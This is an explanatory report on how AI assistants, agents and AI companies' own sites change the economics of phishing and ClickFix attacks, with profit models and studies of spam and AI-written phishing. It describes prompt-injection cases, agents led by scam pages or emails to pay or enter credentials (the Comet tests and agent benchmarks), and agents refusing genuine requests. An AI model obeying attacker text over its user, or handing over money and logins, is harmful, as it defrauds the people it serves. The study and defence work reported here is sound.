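# How trusted AI intermediaries change the economics of social engineering attacks

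## What counts as a trusted AI intermediary, and how does an attack through one work?

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something that harms them or their employer, without breaking any software. For example, a caller might falsely claim to be from the IT department and ask an employee to read out a password. The *social engineering* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions, and in all of them the target is a person.

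Phishing is the form of social engineering most people have encountered. The attacker poses as a bank, shop or employer, by email or on a web page, and asks for something valuable. For example, a message about an undelivered parcel might link to a fake payment page. Most of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry involve this kind of impersonation.

ClickFix is a newer attack in which a web page reports a problem, or asks visitors to prove they are human, and tells them to copy a command and run it on their own computer. Someone trying to install a program might read that the download has failed and that pasting one line into Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands, will fix it. This appeals to attackers because macOS normally checks a downloaded application's origin and signature before running it, and a command the user runs can avoid parts of that check, according to Microsoft's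 (2026) analysis of a campaign against Mac users. The command often installs an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in). A year earlier, Microsoft found that victims mostly reach ClickFix pages through phishing emails, malicious advertisements and compromised websites.

An AI assistant answers and advises. An agent also acts for its user, for example by sending email, buying things or running code. If a delivery is late, an assistant can draft a complaint, and an agent can also send it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes agent systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions in the real world, and excludes chatbots that do not act on their own. As the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre notes in its AI glossary,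 some assistants only produce text while others connect to the user's apps and files, so an assistant may become an agent once its user links a mailbox.

Both kinds of system read text that strangers wrote, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page, email or file so that an AI system reading it treats them as orders. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system approves it. He traces the weakness to how language models work. The model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream, from which it predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it firmly separates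 instructions from material. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this completely. *Not what you've signed up for* had already demonstrated such attacks in 2023. One demonstration hid an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article, which led an AI search system to a second set of instructions.

A trusted AI intermediary is an AI assistant or agent, or the AI company's own site, that stands between an attacker and a victim who already relies on it.

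### Three routes

An attacker can use such an intermediary in three ways, which differ in who is deceived, who takes the harmful step, and whose reputation the attacker exploits and damages.

| Route | Whom the attacker deceives | Who takes the harmful step | Whose reputation the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | The person | The person | The imitated company's |
| Hosted lure | The person | The person | The AI company's, through its web address |
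| Relayed message | The assistant, then the person | The person | The assistant's |
| Deceived agent | The agent | The agent | The user's own |

(To "deceive" an assistant or agent is shorthand. The attacker's text leads the system to do what a deceived person would have done, and the word implies nothing about what the system believes.)

A hosted lure is attacker-written content on an AI company's real web address. It can be a shared chat, a published artifact (a small web page built by a chatbot) or a custom chatbot. The AI model may play no part in the deception. A shared chat, for example, is a fixed page by the time the victim sees it, and the attacker uses it for its address. *The AI Attack Surface*, by the security firm Huntress, describes lures on the real Claude, ChatGPT and Grok sites, including a case where the victim saw no misspelled domain or certificate warning. Custom chatbots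 are a borderline case because a model does answer the visitor. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one that sent its users to a fake security check. It still counts as a hosted lure because the attacker set up the chatbot and the victim trusts the site that hosts it.

With a relayed message, the assistant does take part, because it reads the attacker's content and presents it to its user as its own answer. Even without an injection, an assistant that accurately summarises a deceptive email passes on the lie without the odd sender address and clumsy layout that might have alerted the user. An injected instruction can make this worse by getting the assistant to add its own assurance that the message is genuine.

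A deceived agent acts on its own, with little or no involvement from the user. Sometimes the attacker hides orders in what the agent reads, which NIST calls agent hijacking. But ordinary fraud can be enough. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilt scam websites that were designed to target humans and contained no hidden orders, and some agents paid. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion by conversation. The attacker could only send messages from outside the user's device and could not alter the agent's instructions or plant orders in its tools' output. An attack succeeded if the agent's own actions lost money or leaked sensitive information. *SEA* then repeated the tasks with direct orders mixed into the conversation.

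That separation is less clear in practice than in a laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at AI. A filter that looks for hidden commands is therefore unlikely to catch a plausible lie.

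An agent working inside its user's browser looks like the user to outside services. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, points out that AI browsers work with the user's logged-in accounts, private messages and saved details. A payment order from such an agent looks to the bank like one from a known customer on a known device.

Real attacks mix the routes. For example, an agent may open a fraudulent page on its own and then ask its user to type in the password. The simplest way to classify such cases is by who takes the last harmful step. Here the user does, so the attack counts as a relayed message.

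### One false request, four ways

In an invented example, Ruth keeps the books for a firm of twelve people and pays their wages through an online payroll service. An attacker wants to get into the payroll account and redirect a month's wages. The attacker always uses the same pretext, that the account needs verification by Friday or nobody gets paid.

Sent as an ordinary email, the request carries a link to a copy of the payroll service's login page. It fails if any of the following happens:

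- The mail provider's filter stops it.
- Ruth ignores it, or sees that the sender's address is wrong.
- Her browser blocks the page behind the link. (This happens less often than one might hope. Wu and colleagues cite a measurement in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after 4.5 days on average.)
- She has doubts at the login page, perhaps because her password manager does not recognise the address and offers nothing to fill in.
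- The payroll service asks for a second proof of identity that the attacker cannot supply.

If the attack uses a hosted lure, the request never enters Ruth's inbox, so the mail filter has nothing to inspect. Ruth searches for help with payroll verification and clicks a sponsored result. It opens a shared chat on an AI company's real site, disguised as the payroll service's support guide, which tells her to verify her computer by pasting a command into Terminal. If she checks the address, as security courses teach, she will find that it is genuine. The attack can still fail in other ways. The search company may reject the advertisement. The AI company may take the page down, and Huntress reports that such campaigns can last only hours or days. Ruth may notice a disclaimer like the one Anthropic prints on published artifacts, which warns that the content is "user-generated and unverified",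 or she may wonder why payroll should involve Terminal at all. Her computer may also warn her, since macOS 26.4 and later versions show a warning when users try to paste a potentially malicious command. If none of this stops her, the second proof of identity may not protect her, because an infostealer can take the session cookie from a login she has already completed.

For a relayed message, the attacker goes back to email. Instead of reading the email, Ruth asks her assistant what needs doing today, and the answer includes "verify the payroll account by Friday", with the link. The mail filter, the browser and the payroll service can still stop the attack. The assistant is a new obstacle, because it may leave the email out or flag it as suspicious. If it does neither, Ruth's own check is weaker than before, because she no longer sees the evidence she would have checked.

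Guardio's *Scamlexity*, from August 2025, describes a test very similar to this one. The testers posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address with a link to a real phishing page. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, prompted the user to enter credentials and helped with the form. Guardio doesn't report the number of attempts and has a product to sell, so the test is evidence that the attack can work from start to finish, but little evidence of how often it would.

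Suppose Ruth has an agent with access to her mailbox and saved passwords, and has told it to keep the firm's accounts in order. The agent reads the request, opens the page and fills in the login. Ruth finds out when the wages do not arrive. The attack fails if the model refuses, if the agent has no access to that password, or if the software around it stops the action. OpenAI describes a safeguard of this last kind in ChatGPT. When the system detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. A confirmation step gives Ruth a chance to stop the attack, but she has to judge the agent's account of the request and may never see the original. The payroll service's second proof of identity still blocks the attack, unless the agent can also read her text messages.

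The agent could also check the story. He and colleagues based their difficulty levels partly on whether it can. In the easier tasks, the agent can call a family member who truthfully denies the attacker's story. In harder ones, nobody is available to ask, and in the hardest, accomplices have taken over the channel and confirm the lie. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents spotted a manipulative email at once and refused to comply. But neither seriously considered that the claim might be true, and they checked identity through the same platforms that an attacker might have compromised. If Ruth's payroll service really had needed her to verify the account, agents like these would have left the staff unpaid.

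### Two neighbouring subjects

Criminals also use AI to write better phishing messages and to hold whole conversations with victims. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that research targets, compose messages and adapt to the replies. These agents lower the attacker's costs, and they work even if the victim has never used a chatbot. An attack through a trusted intermediary exploits the AI that the victim uses, which Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* calls a fraud risk "from the other direction". An attacker can use their own AI and exploit the victim's at the same time.

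Brand imitation is easier to confuse with a hosted lure. In June 2026 Microsoft described emails with the sender name "ChatGPT" that asked people to update their payment details, and others in Anthropic's name about a supposed breach of Claude's usage rules. Both resemble Ruth's verification request, but they are ordinary phishing that imitates an AI company instead of a bank. The links led to pages on domains unrelated to the AI companies, and Microsoft stressed that nobody had compromised the AI services themselves. The web address is usually enough to tell the two apart. A page with Claude's logo is imitation if it sits on an unrelated domain, and a hosted lure if it is a public page at Claude's real address.

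One of Microsoft's cases shows how an attacker who imitates an AI product can also reach victims through a real AI assistant. Within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, an attacker set up a fake DeepSeek page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with malware disguised as the installer. The page included a file written for AI-assisted search engines, and some users found the page through AI-assisted search results. An assistant that recommends such a page relays the attacker's message, even though the attacker never tampered with the assistant.

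### From judging a message to delegating a task

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks through an agent differ from phishing mainly in the victim's frame of mind. Someone reading an unsolicited email has some reason to be wary, because it came from outside. A user who gives an agent a task behaves like a manager waiting for a result, and the question changes, in the paper's words, from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The deception also has two stages. The attacker first manipulates the agent, and the agent's output then misleads the user. This is a reason people might drop their guard, but only experiments can show how far they do.

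Delegation can also help defenders. A model that screens Ruth's mail may well detect phishing better than she does on a Friday afternoon. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends 1,000 emails, filters let 100 through (a pass rate of 10%), and 3 of those 100 readers comply (a compliance rate of 3%). If each reader also has an assistant, and the assistants hold back 60 of the 100 messages, then 3 of the remaining 40 readers (7.5%) must comply for the attacker to get the same 3 victims. The attacker gains from going through assistants only if readers' trust in them raises compliance by a larger factor than their screening reduces the number of people reached.

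If agents replace the readers entirely, there is no human compliance to measure, and the attacker needs 3 of the 100 agents to act. People mostly fail independently, but a hundred agents built on the same model may nearly all refuse a message, or many may comply with it at once, which is known as correlated failure. The correlation can be partial. When Guardio repeatedly sent Comet to buy a watch from a fake shop, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes handed the checkout back to the user and sometimes paid.

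## How do attackers make money by deceiving people directly?

The attacker who wants Ruth's payroll login can send the same email to 100,000 other bookkeepers. Whether that pays depends on a short calculation:

profit = (people contacted × pass rate × compliance rate × expected cash per victim) − contact costs − fixed costs

The pass rate is the share of emails that get past filters, and a reader complies by typing in their login. Expected cash per victim is an average over everyone who complies, including the many from whom the attacker gets nothing. Contact costs grow with the number of emails, while fixed costs, such as building the fake login page, stay the same.

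Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even rate, the compliance rate at which income just covers costs:

break-even rate = (contact cost per person + fixed costs ÷ people contacted) ÷ (pass rate × expected cash per victim)

Suppose each email costs one cent, because filters learn to block overused sending domains and the attacker has to keep buying new ones. The fake page costs $500, filters stop nine emails in ten, and each victim brings in $136 on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-cent and $136 estimates; the other figures are invented. An attacker who sends 100,000 emails spends $1,500 and reaches 10,000 readers, so breaking even requires just over 11 of them, or 0.11%, to comply. The attacker makes $2,580 if 30 comply and loses $140 if 10 do.

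If the filters let through one email in a hundred instead of one in ten, the break-even rate rises tenfold, to 1.1%. Halving the cash per victim doubles the break-even rate. Sending more emails has a much smaller effect, because it only spreads the fixed $500 cost over more emails. Even with millions of emails, the break-even rate cannot fall below 0.07%, where the average email brings in just the one cent it costs.

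### Spam in 2008

For years nobody outside the business knew the compliance rate for spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. The researchers ran some of the machines that relayed those orders and changed the links in the emails, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site. According to slides on *Spamalytics*, this covered about 1.5% of Storm's output.

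One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Storm tried to send 347.6 million of these emails, and mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The site had 10,522 visitors, of whom 28 reached the purchase page. The researchers counted each of these as a sale, which works out to one sale for every 12.4 million emails Storm tried to send. Spam filters were a major reason for the low rate. In the researchers' test accounts, about one email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

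Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers for hire charged under $80 per million emails. At $80, this campaign would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 per sale. Pharmacies paid commissions of around 40 to 50%, so the spammers would have needed an average order of about $2,000 to break even. Few people spend that much on pills from an unknown seller. Either the campaign lost money or the spammers paid far less than the going rate, perhaps because they controlled the botnet.

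Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that led to a page offering a program to download. Of that page's 3,827 visitors, 316 (8.3%) ran the program, while only 0.27% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy something. Running a file requires no credit card or immediate payment, which probably explains much of the gap. ClickFix attackers similarly ask people to run code on their own computers.

Most visitors to the pharmacy came within a day of the email, but a tenth came between a week and a month later. Closing such a site after a day or two would have stopped fewer than half of the spammers' visitors.

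### Why effort matters more than postage

Spam can be profitable even at tiny response rates because sending one more email costs almost nothing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Cormac Herley, Microsoft Research, 2010) contrasts scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, with targeted attacks, which take work for every person. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so must earn much more from each. That works only if a few people have most of the money and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley says this helps explain why so many careless people come to no harm, since attacking them would earn too little to justify the time.

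Effort also explains why some scammers say they are from Nigeria, even though the Nigerian version of advance-fee fraud is well known. In this fraud, a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for a payment to release it. Sending the emails takes little effort. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains the argument, most of the effort goes into dealing with people who reply, some of whom see through the story and drop out without paying. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) treats these people as false positives, like healthy patients whom a medical test flags as ill. An absurd story discourages them from replying, so the people who do reply are mostly the most gullible.

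Suppose, using invented numbers, that each victim pays $2,000 and each reply costs the scammer $30 in time. A plausible story draws 1,000 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay. The scammer collects $20,000 but spends $30,000 worth of time on correspondence, for a loss of $10,000. An absurd story draws only 50 replies, 8 of them from people who will pay. It brings in $16,000 for $1,500 of work, for a profit of $14,500. The profit formula above leaves out the cost of correspondence, so it overstates the profit from any fraud that needs a long conversation.

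Ordinary phishing may not pay well either. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2026) cites a 2016 simulation which suggested that phishing is generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up.

### What AI writing changed

Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to one person, used to be the clearest case of work for every victim. In their 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues tested whether AI could do that work. They recruited 101 people, through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

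- The control group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it.
- The second group received an email by human experts, offering places on research projects.
- For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email based on it.
- The fourth group received emails from the same tool, but a person could correct the profile or the text first.

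In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The experts' email and the AI tool alone each got 54%, and the AI tool with human help got 56%. An AI email cost about four cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. The AI models refused open requests for phishing emails, but this barely slowed the researchers, since a good phishing email can read exactly like a legitimate one. With 25 people in a group, any of these click rates could easily be ten percentage points off. The experiment shows that people clicked AI emails far more often than ordinary spam, but it was too small to rank them against the experts' email.

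A click earns the attacker nothing by itself. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks end in money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 2.35% as the median, 0.6% for the weakest industry and 7.9% for the strongest. At the median rate, an AI email earns 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or about $1.72. They assumed that each email takes the attacker one minute and costs five cents, which gives about $100 an hour. They then subtracted the average US hourly wage of $34.55, because the attacker could have taken a job instead, leaving about $66 an hour.

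| | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI alone | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who clicked | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Time per email | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Hourly profit over a US wage, if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| The same, if 2.35% pay | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| The same, if 7.9% pay | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
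| Hourly profit over a Russian wage, if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$5.1 | −$4.6 | $17.9 | $4.5 |
| The same, if 2.35% pay | −$4.0 | −$2.0 | $94.8 | $36.5 |
| The same, if 7.9% pay | −$0.6 | $6.1 | $338.6 | $137.9 |

These figures exaggerate the advantage of AI because they count half an hour of the human experts' time for every recipient, even though everyone in that group got the same email. Spread over 25 people, half an hour comes to a little over a minute each. At the median conversion rate, the experts would then earn about $52 an hour over a US wage instead of losing $31, which is not far behind the AI tool. Heiding and colleagues answer that a shared email works for a small group with common interests but is unlikely to work for a large and varied one. That is plausible. Attackers could always afford to write one good email for 25 similar people, so the real gain from AI is that they can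 now afford to write 25,000 different emails for 25,000 different people.

The attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At Russian wages, the attacker recovers that sum after 2,859 targets if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, 10,213 if 2.35% do, and 54,123 if only 0.6% do. The 2026 version of the study replaces the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25 an hour, which lowers these break-even points to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860 targets. The conversion rate, which nobody has measured, affects the break-even point far more than the wage does.

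### Why clicks are not losses

Marketing rates could be too high or too low for phishing, because shoppers who click on an advertisement may want the product, whereas nobody wants to lose a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails of the kind an attacker might send from inside an organisation. Of 684 recipients of AI-written versions, 87 (12.7%) clicked and 35 (5.1%) entered data on the page behind the link. About 40% of those who clicked therefore entered data, a much higher rate than the 2.35% in Heiding's median case. The two figures are compatible if only about one in 17 cases of data entry leads to a financial loss for the target. A stolen password may be out of date, the account may require a second proof of identity, or the attacker may find no way to get the money out.

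Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into cash, and say their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. Their calculation doesn't account for emails blocked by filters either. If filters stop half the emails, income halves while costs stay the same.

A much larger test also found a lower click rate. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only an email address, their system searched the web, had AI models write a profile of each person and generated a matching email. Of the people sent these emails, 10.0% clicked. The click rate for generic emails was about 4%, whether a person or an AI model had written them. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of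 100 emails got a click rate of 24.2%.

The gap between 10% and 4% overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees the web search had found nothing about. The study also sent generic emails to about 600 people with a public profile, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email. Among comparable people, personalisation may have less than doubled the click rate. Having more information about a target did not help either, as the people with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than the rest, and the AI models tended to stray from the facts when given many.

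Personalisation can still be profitable because it costs less than three cents per email. If it raises the click rate from 6% to 10%, the attacker spends $3 more per hundred emails and gets four more clicks, at 75 cents each. A click is worth $3.20 on Heiding's median assumptions and 82 cents at the lowest conversion rate, which barely covers the cost. The human researcher's emails got more clicks, but each of those clicks costs over a dollar in labour at the global average wage and about $17 at the US average. Writing by hand therefore still makes sense for targeting one particular finance director, but AI is more economical for targeting a whole university.

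The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the study's click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which pushed the rates up. That effect may have been small, because the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

A filter built on an AI model might do much better. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25% of them, including every one written by AI. A filter that good would cut the pass rate to 2.75% and raise the attacker's break-even rate 36-fold compared with no filter. The model also cleared all 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that is far too few to show that such a filter is usable. A filter that wrongly blocked 1 in 100 legitimate emails would still clear all 18 about five times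 in six.

Other 2026 studies measured opinions instead of clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personal detail and told them what the emails were. With each level, the odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Details that matched a person's job made an email more credible, while wrong or vague details made it look fake. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and found that ten posts per person were enough. The emails were rated more personal and more believable than 4,000 real phishing emails, but none were sent, so the study has no compliance rate.

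AI may also make Herley's explanation of the Nigerian prince story out of date. The absurd story is profitable because handling replies is expensive and the story puts off sceptical people. If an AI model handles the correspondence for ten cents a reply instead of $30, the plausible story in the example above earns $19,900 and the absurd one about $16,000. Scammers would then have no reason to put off sceptical people, and clumsy messages would become rarer.

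### What a victim is worth

Cheaper messages do not help an attacker who cannot get the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) argues that getting the money out is the bottleneck, and that passwords are plentiful by comparison. A bank can reverse a transfer that its customer never authorised. The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who accepts the stolen money into their own account and sends it on by an irreversible method. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule is left with the debt. A thief with 1,000 bank passwords and enough mules for ten transfers can use only ten of the passwords. Stealing twice as many passwords without recruiting more mules would bring in no extra money, so the expected cash per victim would halve.

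Sellers of spam-advertised goods faced a similar constraint because few banks handled their payments. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced the business from the email to the delivery of the goods, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, replicas and software. Replacing a bank willing to take such payments is much harder than replacing a blocked domain, which costs a spammer about a dollar.

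Cryptocurrency has probably eased the bottleneck since then, because no bank can reverse the payments. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, cases involving cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses for 2025. Most of that has little to do with stolen passwords. The victims of fake investment schemes, the largest category, typically send the money themselves. Attackers who do steal logins can also sell them, for much less than the accounts might yield, because the buyer takes on the work and risk of getting the money out.

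How much an attacker makes from each victim therefore varies enormously with the kind of fraud. The table applies four such amounts to the campaign from the beginning of this section, which cost $1,500 and reached 10,000 readers.

| Cash per victim | Amount | Victims needed to cover $1,500 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a login, at an assumed price | $10 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Heiding and colleagues' estimate | $136 | 11 | 0.11% |
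| Average loss per phishing complaint to the FBI | $1,127 | 1.3 | 0.013% |
| Average loss per business email compromise complaint to the FBI | $123,000 | 0.012 | 0.00012% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked mailbox, and gets a company to send a payment to the wrong account. On these figures, one success would pay for about 80 such campaigns. But the costs are higher than that suggests, because this fraud takes research, correspondence and money mules. Criminals also keep less than the average losses the FBI reports, because mules take a share and an FBI team tries to freeze transfers that victims report quickly. People who lost a lot are probably more likely to complain, which would raise the averages.

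Account takeover, in which a criminal gets into a victim's existing account, falls between the two FBI rows. The FBI received about 4,700 such complaints, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 each. Its figures don't help much in estimating what an infostealer infection is worth, because only 893 complaints fell under malware in 2025 and a victim whose session cookie was stolen may never learn how the thief got in.

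Phishing and spoofing drew more complaints than any other crime, 191,561 out of about a million, but accounted for only 1% of the losses. This may be partly because phishing is often the first step in another fraud, and the loss is recorded under that fraud. The totals also leave out everyone who never complained. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what people reported to the FBI.

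Phishing complaints to the FBI have fallen since 2023, which is surprising if AI has made phishing much cheaper. They rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, by Heiding and colleagues' count from FBI reports, then fell to about 193,000 in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), and barely changed in 2025. Attacks remain very common. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which recorded just over a million in the first quarter of 2025. Complaints may have fallen because filters have improved, criminals have moved to more lucrative frauds, or people no longer recognise the email that started the trouble. Complainants linked AI to $893 million of their 2025 losses, about 4% of the total, though few victims can tell who or what wrote the message that fooled them.

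## What do ClickFix campaigns show about lures hosted on AI companies' own sites?

An attacker can avoid email filters by waiting for people like Ruth to come looking for help. Criminals have done this with pages on the real ChatGPT, Grok and Claude sites, usually using ClickFix, in which the victim copies a command and runs it. ClickFix was already common on ordinary web pages and worked there without an AI company's name, so the question is whether a trusted address makes it more effective.

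### Why attackers want the victim to run the command

A hacked web page could once install malware without the visitor doing anything. Browsers such as Chrome and Edge have made this nearly impossible, according to Hudson Rock's *The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* (2025), so criminals now persuade visitors to install it themselves.

The victim's help gets the attacker past several checks. Email filters don't apply if the victim arrives from a search engine or a hacked website. The browser detects only that someone copied text, which is routine. Security software then detects the user opening a system tool and entering a command, as IT staff often do. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) adds that these commands load the malware directly into memory, so antivirus software has no file to scan. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* points out that Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that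 checks downloaded applications, does not inspect commands typed into Terminal.

Security software can still catch the malware by its behaviour, for example when an unknown program starts reading the browser's saved passwords. ClickFix attacks are hard to block at the point of entry, but defenders detect many of them afterwards. The best-known figure for how common they are comes from attacks that Microsoft detected.

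### How common is ClickFix?

Among attacks in notifications from Microsoft's Defender Experts, ClickFix was the way in for 47%, ahead of phishing (35%), password spraying, or trying common passwords on many accounts (10%), compromised or manipulated web pages (7%) and software vulnerabilities (1%). People often misquote the 47% as a share of all intrusions. Defender Experts is a service in which Microsoft's analysts monitor the systems of paying organisations, so the figures exclude home users and attacks that the analysts missed.

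The same report includes a very different breakdown by the intelligence firm Intel 471, which studied access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access. Brokers got in with stolen or guessed credentials 80% of the time and through software vulnerabilities 17% of the time. ClickFix has no category of its own. Both breakdowns could be right, because a ClickFix page may deliver an infostealer, the infostealer may take a password, and a broker may then log in with it. The same attack could then be counted as ClickFix based on its first step or as a stolen credential based on its last. Similarly, a phishing email that leads to a ClickFix page could go in either of Microsoft's two largest categories.

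The 47% figure is also an average over a year in which ClickFix grew quickly. Microsoft dates the surge to November 2024, four months into a reporting year that began in July. If ClickFix was rare before then, its share in the later months must have been well above 47%.

It is less clear whether ClickFix has kept that share. In the summary of its next report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix-style deception among the heavily exploited ways to gain access, but the summary's main findings include no new percentage.

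### The ErrTraffic kit and its 60% success rate

Running a ClickFix campaign takes little skill. In December 2025, Hudson Rock found a kit called ErrTraffic on sale for $800 on Russian-language crime forums. The buyer adds one line of code to a hacked website. The kit then turns the page's text into gibberish for selected visitors and offers a button that supposedly repairs it. It has versions for Windows, Mac, Linux and Android, and it skips visitors from countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan, which helps Russian-speaking criminals avoid trouble with local police.

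At the $10 per stolen login assumed earlier, a buyer recovers the kit's price after 80 victims, or after six at Heiding and colleagues' figure of $136. The price has since risen. LevelBlue, another security company, reports asking prices of $380 for a month's rental and $3,000 to $4,500 for the full source code. Sellers can usually raise prices only if buyers are making money, but the newer version may do more, and buyers may not have paid these prices.

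The kit can also supply some of its own traffic. Infostealers take saved passwords, including those that people use to manage websites. An attacker can use these to put the lure on more websites, whose visitors then lose their passwords too. Hudson Rock describes this loop but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Hudson Rock also reports that some campaigns infect nearly 60% of the visitors who interact with the lure. The number comes from the kit's own dashboard, which showed 34 views and 20 "downloads", or 58.8%. There are several reasons not to treat this as a success rate for ClickFix:

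- Hudson Rock itself thinks the 34 views were probably a test campaign. The visitors may have been the criminals themselves.
- A "download" means that someone clicked the repair button. In the ClickFix version, the visitor still has to open a system tool, paste the command and run it, and security software may stop what follows.
- The kit chooses who sees the lure, so people who visited the hacked website without seeing it are not among the 34.
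- Even if all 34 were ordinary victims, a sample this small is compatible with a true click rate anywhere from about 42% to 74%.

The dashboard's other numbers also seem unreliable, since it attributes 69% of the activity to Windows and 36% to Android, a total of 105%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people visit a hacked website and the kit shows the lure to 400 of them. At the dashboard's rate of 58.8%, 235 click the button. If 40 of those run the command and security software stops 10, the attacker infects 30 people. That is 7.5% of the people who saw the lure and 3% of the website's visitors, but the dashboard would still show 58.8%. The 8.3% for Storm's postcard page is more reliable because Kanich and colleagues controlled the page and counted real visitors.

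The 60% figure rests on 20 clicks, but Censys' *ErrTraffic*, a technical analysis of the kit, repeats it as a reported conversion rate "approaching 60%" without giving the sample size.

### Shared chats on ChatGPT and Grok

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infostealer infection that the firm's analysts investigated on a customer's Mac on 5 December 2025. There was no phishing email or fake installer, and at first the analysts could not find how the malware had arrived. The user had searched Google for how to clear disk space on macOS, and two of the top results were shared chats, one on ChatGPT's real site and one on Grok's. The user opened the ChatGPT chat and ran the command it recommended.

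The attackers created a ChatGPT conversation that ended in a malicious "fix" and used the standard share button to give it a public link. It looked like any other ChatGPT answer, with numbered steps and assurances that the command would not touch personal data. Disk cleanup made a plausible subject because people do sometimes use Terminal for it. A request to paste a command to verify a payroll account would have seemed much odder.

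The command installed AMOS, a widely sold Mac infostealer. AMOS used a plain text prompt to get the computer's password, which gave it full control of the machine. It then collected browser logins, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. It also replaced the companion apps for two popular brands of hardware wallet, if installed, with fakes that prompted users for their recovery phrase. A thief needs only that phrase to empty the wallet, and doesn't need money mules.

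Huntress found similar chats for several rewordings of the same question, so the attackers were evidently targeting a range of related searches. It describes only one victim, which proves that the method works but doesn't show how often. It gives neither a view count for the chats nor a date on which OpenAI or xAI, the company behind Grok, removed them.

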